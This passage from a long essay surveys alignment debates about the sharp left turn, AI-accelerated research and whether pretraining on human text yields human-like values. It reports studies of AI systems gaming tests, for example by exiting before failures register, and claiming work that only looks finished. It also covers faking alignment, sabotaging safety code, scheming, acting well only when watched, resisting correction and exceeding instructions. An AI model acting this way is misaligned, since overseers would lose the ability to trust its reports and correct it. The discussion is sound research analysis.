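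He thinks alignment would mostly survive both. For AI research, he lists eight alignment techniques, including learning from human feedback and the labelled pretraining text that Korbak's group tested, and eleven recent capability advances, such as new network designs and more efficient ways to share work among processors. He doesn't expect the advance to ruin the technique in any of the 88 pairs, though some would need extra engineering. He worries more about the data route, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture, and repeated training on AI-made data could move those values away from human ones.

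Pope also rejects step 3 of Soares's argument. In his view, each person's brain is trained from birth in the world it lives in, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data, rather than one system that trained in one environment and then behaved differently in another. This makes people's use of condoms a poor guide to how a finished model will behave in new situations. The argument is less reassuring about models that developers keep training.

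### Three replies to Pope

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, thinks Pope is too sure of the history. Other animals pass on some of what they learn, since young animals imitate their parents and beavers leave dams behind for their offspring. Monkeys even have mirror neurons, which respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do it, and which make up about a tenth of the cells in two regions of the monkey cortex. Animals could therefore copy behaviour long before people existed, and if copying more had been so advantageous, it is odd that it took so long to evolve.

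Kulveit suggests that something else may have changed, such as the use of fire, better cooperation or symbolic language. A change like language could have been sudden, because it depends on finding a particular trick rather than on gradually transmitting more information. If so, AI might also come across a trick with large consequences. Defenders of Pope can reply that imitation transmits skills but very little general knowledge, so language could still be what first let people pass on enough of what they knew. That reply supports the importance of culture, but not Pope's claim to know that the human leap had no lesson for AI.

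Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, argues that both of Pope's routes to fast progress closely resemble culture. AIs that help to train AIs are like people working out how to teach, and AIs that gather their own data are like parents who prepare lessons for their children. He doesn't think progress has to jump by a factor of thousands in one step to count as a left turn. Farming societies lasted millennia and industrial ones centuries, and he would consider it sharp enough if a few years of AI-run research led to something far beyond us. He also objects that experiments on today's systems, which Pope finds reassuring, are evidence about more general systems only if alignment techniques carry over, which is the point in dispute.

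The two also disagree about what counts as evidence. Mowshowitz imagines that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Everyone would then feel more relaxed about AI, so the history we actually have should worry us at least a little. Pope replied that an observation supports a hypothesis only as far as it is likelier if the hypothesis is true. The relevant number is

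$$\frac{P(\text{human leap}\mid\text{optimisers tend to produce leaps})}{P(\text{human leap}\mid\text{no such tendency})}$$

Pope thinks culture made the leap nearly certain whether or not there is a general tendency, which would make the likelihood ratio about 1 and the leap almost no evidence. That conclusion depends on his being nearly certain about culture. Suppose we are 70% sure of his explanation, and that if he is wrong, a leap without a general tendency had only a 20% chance. The overall chance of a leap without a general tendency is then $0.7\times1+0.3\times0.2=0.76$, and the ratio is about 1.3. Someone who gave a general tendency a 10% chance should then raise it to about 13%. Mowshowitz is right that human evolution is evidence, but on numbers like these it is weak.

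Byrnes has the most serious reply, because he agrees with Pope that evolution is very unlike the way people will probably train advanced AI. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wants people to have many surviving descendants, so she gives them a learning algorithm and drives such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests the design in Africa at that time, where it works well, and then leaves it alone until 2025, when she returns to find ice cream, contraception and video games. Her design is the same, but people have invented options that she never considered when she chose the drives.

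Byrnes thinks the key ability is autonomous learning, in which a learner keeps improving without new training data from outside. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Autonomous learning requires producing new ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them indefinitely. Byrnes thinks Pope concentrates on how much information people transmit and neglects how they select ideas and build on them. When Byrnes wrote, publicly available models could select ideas within a prompt, but they couldn't keep the results permanently.

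Byrnes also argues that values would fall behind because nothing in nature corrects a bad goal the way experiments and logic correct a false belief. Experiments and logic apply in any field, so the same habits of enquiry work in seventeenth-century physics and modern biology. Optimists, including Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge, reply that knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. For example, an AI could learn that people don't want a deadly new virus even if nobody has shown it how to make one. Byrnes accepts that this works while people supervise each step, but he doubts it will hold once an AI keeps rethinking its own ideas without supervision.

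Pope also answered the point about autonomous learning, saying that a model can improve by producing many attempts and training on the best ones, but only while it can judge attempts better than it can make them. Chess and formal proof allow this because a program can check who won or whether a proof is valid. Few other fields have a quick, reliable test of which theory or strategy is better, so the model eventually misjudges which attempts are better. Byrnes's mathematicians are the counterexample, since people built mathematics for centuries before any software could check a proof, and their judgement improved as they went. Byrnes and Pope differ mainly on whether a language model's judgement can improve in the same way.

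### How fast AI-run research is moving

One of Pope's routes is now partly open. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. Agents succeeded by themselves 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people remain central to the work. The gains are large, but they took seven months and were uneven across tasks, much as Pope expected.

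Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, describes stronger evidence of acceleration. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to confidential research and results from unreleased models. It found that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that figure uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It also said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

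A faster pace doesn't show that progress has begun to feed itself. Cunningham and colleagues say that acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems alone are enough to keep speeding up progress, without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power. Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

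$$r\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

Here $r$ is how much more efficient training methods become with 1% more research effort, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much effective research effort grows when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much capabilities rise when training methods become 1% more efficient. Each improvement leads to a larger one if the product is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1, in which case the process fades.

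They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By their calculation, the condition holds if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%, which puts the product at about 0.6. In the simplest version of their model, with the three numbers constant and training computation fixed, a steady rate of progress would be

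$$\frac{1}{1-0.6}=2.5$$

times what the growth in researchers and experiments would produce without the loop. A loop well short of sustaining itself could therefore roughly double the speed of progress, so METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't imply that the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model, and adds that the reverse can also happen, with progress becoming self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

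The 9% estimate is weak because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power their research agents use. Cunningham and colleagues say the loop appears to be getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. Narrow capabilities, such as making code run faster, are enough to improve AI training. Broad ones, such as running a business, might not improve as fast, because the work is harder to check. Even narrow progress can stall. If training depends on two processes that take equal time and AI speeds up only one, training can never become more than twice as fast. The sharp left turn that Soares forecasts requires broad capabilities, so faster AI research wouldn't by itself confirm his forecast.

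There is much less evidence that models can do what Byrnes has in mind. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. The model had access to graded answers to practice problems and could test each edit before submitting it. Its best edit raised its score on unfamiliar maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But in the main version of the experiment, the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, which Byrnes considers essential. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has shown self-improvement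 that reliably speeds up.

AI-run research has sped up AI progress unevenly and over many months, so Pope's prediction fits 2026 best. Mowshowitz can fairly say that a doubling is only the beginning. The leap Byrnes predicts remains untested, because no system has the ability that would cause it.

### Falling behind without a leap

Alignment could also fall behind because research on it is slower. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safety measures. It adds that the more of this research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. This could happen without a sudden change in how a model generalises, and the argument doesn't depend on human evolution. Companies can respond by moving researchers to safety work. At OpenAI,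 the documented time that researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, though this doesn't show how much they achieved.

Pope's claim that alignment techniques survive new capability methods has a mixed record. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress on difficult tasks, and in experiments by Baines's group it weakened values taught through documents, though it didn't in Anthropic's. Pope said engineers could fix roughly this kind of interference, provided that someone measures it. In 2023 he proposed an easy test, which is to pick an alignment technique and a capability technique at random and check whether the second weakens the first. Running this test regularly would reveal a gradual loss of alignment, but it couldn't rule out Soares's forecast, because he expects today's techniques to keep passing until the leap in capabilities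 comes.

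## Does training on human text make human-like values likely?

Soares expects an AI to end up with goals its developers didn't choose, much as people evolved to have goals other than genetic fitness. Many optimists think language models should be easier to align than this comparison suggests. Natural selection never gave our ancestors a description of genetic fitness, but pretraining text is full of people describing what they value and arguing about it. According to the human-data reading, a model pretrained on this text therefore starts close to human concepts and values.

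### What evolution couldn't select for

Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) starts from the idea that a learner can't come to value something it has no concept of. No ancestral human had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so people couldn't differ in how much they valued it, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. For people to value it, the genome would have had to include an innate model of DNA and of how behaviour affects its spread, because early humans couldn't have learned either from experience. Everyone experienced food, pain and other people, so evolution could attach drives to those instead.

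Words such as "fair", "cruel" and "promise" appear often in human text, and a model can't predict the sentences around them well without learning how people use them. Pretraining therefore gives the model these concepts before anyone rewards it for anything, and later training only has to select among them.

A rough calculation shows why selecting should be easy. Picking out one of the 2.1 million features that Wang's group found in GPT-4o takes

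$$\log_2(2.1\times10^{6})\approx 21\ \text{bits}$$

Even a short set of training examples carries far more information than that. The calculation assumes that what developers want corresponds to one feature, which is unlikely for something as complicated as good character. The calculation applies equally to bad character, since the toxic persona was one of those features.

In 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, extended the argument in "AI is easy to control". They reason that human values can't be very complicated, because children learn them within a few years. They also expect a model to learn morality before it becomes powerful, and then to want help staying moral. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, agrees that an AI could learn what people value and guesses that a full description of those values would take less than a gigabyte.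 But he points out that children are born ready to want chocolate and cooperation. An alien child with an instinct to eat other children could learn our language from the same upbringing and still want to eat them.

### Evidence from how people learn values

Pope thinks a person's own upbringing is better evidence about AI than evolution is. Evolution shaped people's values indirectly, through their learning and reward circuits, whereas gradient descent adjusts a model directly. Researchers can also study billions of people but only one instance of human evolution. In 2022 he based his expectations about an AI's values about 60% on human learning, about 4% on evolution, and the rest on sources such as economics and machine-learning results. He later shifted a lot of weight to the machine-learning results.

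Pope's evidence is that people's values resemble what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't use great power to rid the world of them. He doesn't claim that people pursue reward itself. If a button gave you the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone you loved, you probably wouldn't press it, because you already care about that person. He takes this as a sign that values can survive a large increase in power.

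A reader asked Pope whether a snake with human-level intelligence, raised among people, would share their values. He replied that it would probably learn very different ones, because its reward circuits would differ. This is an important concession, since it means that exposure to human culture isn't enough. A language model has no inherited reward circuits, so the argument that human text makes human-like values likely depends on pretraining to replace some of what those circuits provide, and on developers choosing decent rewards afterwards.

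Belrose finds reason for optimism even in evolution, arguing that it gave humans goals that are easy to teach. Food, love and revenge give plenty of feedback within a lifetime, while genetic fitness gives almost none. Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, replied that this looks more like lowering the target until it was easy to hit. He also argued that evolution had millions or billions of attempts, and that a failed one rarely threatened the rest. He added that some people do care about remote goals, and gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about wasting the resources of the universe. Belrose answered that those goals took thousands of years of culture to develop, and that developers could teach them to an AI by having it imitate the human reasoning that leads to them.

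### Knowing a value and holding it

Samin objects that learning what people want doesn't make an AI want it too, and Soares makes the same point in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. A fraudster, for example, may understand his victims' values very well without sharing them. Similarly, a model could predict human preferences accurately while caring about something that coincides with them only during training.

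Some of the experiments support this objection. Claude's base model showed no aversion to the poisoning program in the coin-flip test, and Baines's models could recite the charter and then break it. The objection is right about base models, but post-training did give Claude that aversion, so the objection doesn't show that it is hard to get a model from knowing human values to caring about them.

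*Alignment is proven tractable* makes a similar distinction. It argues that debates about AI risk until about 2022 assumed nobody could convey human values to a computer at all, and that language models can now take in much of what people mean, which makes alignment tractable but doesn't solve it.

Samin argues that the step is hard because, as training gives a model more general ways of planning, nothing makes gradient descent keep the goals that the model's older, messier circuits served. An AI with almost any goal could earn a high score if it understood that doing so would help it pursue that goal later. Pope and Belrose had claimed that gradient descent would dismantle an AI's secret plan to kill its makers, because training could put the same circuits to better use. Samin replies that if the plan produces perfect behaviour in training, gradient descent has nothing to correct.

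In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope dispute one argument that an AI is likely to be a schemer, meaning that it behaves well only until it can take power. The argument is that schemers are likely because they could have any of countless goals. Belrose and Pope point out that the same reasoning implies neural networks should nearly always fail on new examples, since far more of the networks that fit the training data would fail on new examples than succeed. In practice, trained networks usually do quite well on new examples, because gradient descent doesn't choose at random among the networks that fit the training data.

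This defeats the argument from numbers alone, but it doesn't establish which goals gradient descent favours. The human-data reading suggests that it favours goals that require only a small change to the pretrained weights. The experiments in which training a narrow bad habit brought out a whole character fit that idea. They also show that the goal requiring the smallest change may not be the one developers wanted.

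### Predicting people isn't the same as being one

Yudkowsky disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a model trained on human text will think like a human. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting every next word on the internet would take more than human intelligence, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. One line is

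$$62{,}615{,}533\qquad 7{,}907\qquad 7{,}919$$

An author can write a product followed by its two prime factors by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model gets the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the primes accurately. If the model has learned that the author used the first 1,000 primes but can't factor, its loss from guessing one of them is about 10 bits, while a model that can factor has almost no loss. Gradient descent therefore rewards the ability to factor, which the author never needed.

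Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained on human text thought like people. He notes that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't work like a handaxe.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that people, described at the same level as language models, are predictors too, because a brain constantly predicts what it will sense next. We don't conclude from this that a person cares only about predicting. Likewise, we can't tell what a model cares about from the prediction task alone, which weakens both Yudkowsky's inference and any simple version of the optimists'.

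A model can predict a handaxe using concepts such as stone and angle, but to predict a person it needs that person's concepts, including what they find shameful or kind. The human-data reading requires a model to have those concepts and to act on them after post-training, but it doesn't require the model to think the way humans do. Yudkowsky's argument still gives a reason for caution, because if the model calculates in a way that people don't, human-sounding explanations of its conduct may be poor evidence of how it reached its decisions.

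Carlsmith doubts that an AI's motives must be human-like to be safe. Image models classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways, and changes too small for a person to notice can fool them, yet many are reliable enough to use. An AI with strange motives might likewise be safe enough. Still, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to turn down chances to gain power over people.

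### Turning observation into behaviour

Byrnes accepts much of the reading for present models but denies that it will hold for future ones. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes pretraining as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When a certain word comes next in the training text, the model becomes more likely to write that word in the same context. Nothing comparable happens in a person. Hearing someone speak improves your predictions of what they will say, but your own speech depends on commands to your mouth, and you copy someone only if you want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, or avoid it because someone he despises does.

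Byrnes gives the example of a man queuing for ice cream. By watching him, you can learn what he wants and what happens to people who queue. That gives you a reason to queue only if you already want ice cream or care about fitting in. Most people do care about fitting in, which Byrnes attributes to social drives that evolution built into the brain's reward system. Without such drives, other people's conduct is only information, which a kind person or a murderer could use.

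He expects advanced AI to learn more like a brain, getting all its wants from a reward signal that engineers write. Such an AI would observe human kindness without copying it, so it would lose the advantage language models get from pretraining. He thinks the human genome produces compassion with something like dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

Byrnes had raised an earlier form of this objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Belrose rejected it, saying that their case holds for any AI whose developers can adjust its weights directly, whether or not it resembles a language model. That reply defends the part of their case about control but not the human-data reading, which depends on the model learning to produce human behaviour.

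A developer might instead reward the new AI according to a language model's judgment of its conduct, so that the language model's inherited values would shape what the new AI learns. Byrnes doubts this would work. When reinforcement learning optimizes a language model heavily against a learned judge, the model tends to find nonsense that the judge scores highly, such as one word repeated over and over. He thinks a more capable learner would find dangerous loopholes rather than harmless ones, and that any reward based on observed behaviour also rewards not getting caught. Nobody has built the kind of AI he has in mind, so neither side can test this yet.

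### Does reinforcement learning overwrite the inheritance?

The most pressing objection concerns language models themselves, because long reinforcement learning rewards them for results rather than for resembling people. Byrnes uses invented odds that a model will write a correct proof of a hard theorem to illustrate how much each training stage contributes. The last column shows how many times each stage doubles those odds.

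| After which stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | $10^{-50}$ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 95% of the total, so on numbers like these it makes sense to see later training as favouring some inherited patterns over others. But a few bits can change behaviour a lot. If a base model is 30 times as likely to behave well throughout a task as to behave well only while someone is checking, making the two equally likely takes $\log_2 30\approx4.9$ bits, the same amount the final stage adds in the table.

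Learning from feedback doesn't change this ratio, because the two kinds of behaviour look the same to the people rating them. It mostly removes rude and incoherent answers. Byrnes thinks this explains why chatbots seemed so nice before long reinforcement learning. Rewarding results could then shift the ratio. If the deceptive kind of behaviour succeeds 10% more often and each round of training favours it by that much, the odds would be even after

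$$n=\frac{\ln 30}{\ln 1.1}\approx 36\ \text{rounds}$$

With accurate checks, deceptive attempts would fail more often, and the model would lose less good character for each gain in competence. Byrnes calls this ratio an exchange rate. He thinks developers can improve it by fixing faulty training tasks but doubts they can eliminate the loss.

Pope is more hopeful. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that a company would have to make three mistakes to repeat evolution's failure. It would have to build a learner whose own training signal had nothing to do with human values, give that learner about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and then leave it to run unsupervised. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks comes close to the first mistake, since passing a test has little to do with human values. It avoids the other two because developers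 set the rewards and can step in. Pope also expects that rewarding an action in one situation will mostly make similar actions more likely in similar situations.

In a study that Anthropic published in late 2025, researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on real training tasks where they knew it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests could report a failure. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

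Preventing the cheating stopped the wider misconduct, and more varied safety training reduced it. Another method, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it showed much less of the wider misconduct.

That last result is hard to explain if reinforcement learning erased what the model had inherited. The rewards were the same with and without the permission. Only the meaning of the cheating changed, just as the meaning of the insecure code changed when users asked for it. Nothing would lead a network that hadn't learned from human text which bad traits go together to go from exiting a test early to sabotaging research. What the model inherited from human text seems to have spread the misconduct, and it also let the researchers limit the spread simply by permitting the cheating.

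The remedy has limits. In separate experiments, Anthropic trained models on examples of bad behaviour and found that the prompts that draw out a behaviour most strongly tend to protect best against learning it. The relationship is noisy, though, so developers may find it hard to choose a good prompt in advance. In some cases longer training weakened the protection. The prompt also has to name the misbehaviour, so developers can't write one for a kind of cheating they haven't noticed.

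Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that the problem persists in released models. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AIs safely, blames faulty rewards on tasks that are hard to check, where a model can earn credit for work that only looks finished. It suspects the behavior is closer to habit, accompanied by motivated reasoning and made-up explanations, and doesn't find signs of coherent bad goals or deliberate sabotage. The same description would fit many people under pressure to hit a target, but Redwood thinks the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

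What a model inherits from pretraining may also resist later training. Ji's group found signs that models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, and Tice and colleagues cite such evidence to argue that a base model shouldn't be treated as neutral. If so, reinforcement learning would have to keep working against the inheritance, and that resistance helps only if the inheritance is good.

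In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases of agents that went beyond their instructions. Both sides can explain them. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a task may have learned from its rewards that only the result counts, as Byrnes fears, or it may be doing what a determined hacker in its training text would do. We also can't tell from these incidents whether human text made the misconduct more or less likely, because they include no comparison with agents that had the same rewards but different pretraining.

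### What would change the assessment

Models' good behaviour so far is weaker evidence of human-like values than it seems. *Alignment will happen by default* asks why models that have never thought about taking over should suddenly start. It describes Claude Opus 3 as strongly aligned, saying that the model resists attempts to make it harmful and accepts being shut down if there is a good reason. It concedes that the model has also resisted correction. However, a scheming model would also give reassuring answers, and a model can imitate the many reassuring answers it has read.

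*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares rely on extended metaphor and don't offer a theory that data could refute. Byrnes's pessimistic argument is easier to test because it predicts that models will behave worse as reinforcement learning increases. The following observations would help distinguish these views.

| What to observe | Supports the human-data reading | Counts against it |
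|---|---|---|
| One base model given more and more reinforcement learning | Misconduct levels off once the rewards are accurate | Misconduct keeps growing even with accurate rewards |
| Two networks given the same rewards, one of them pretrained on human text | The one pretrained on human text treats people better in new situations | No difference, or the other one does better |
| How misconduct spreads | It follows moral associations found in human text | It serves a goal with no counterpart in that text |
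| Agents that have good reason to think nobody is watching | They behave much as they do when watched | They behave well only when watched |

The second comparison would be the most informative but the hardest to run, because a network with no pretraining on human text can barely do the tasks. Researchers could approximate it by training two otherwise identical models, one of them on text with discussion of morality filtered out, as Tice's group did with discussion of AI. If both models responded to reinforcement learning in the same way, human descriptions of right and wrong would matter much less than optimists think.

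Any large company could make the first comparison by saving copies of a model throughout its reinforcement learning and testing each one as an agent. The rewards would have to be accurate, because if misconduct grew under faulty rewards, that would mostly be evidence about the rewards. On hard tasks, developers often can't tell which rewards are faulty.
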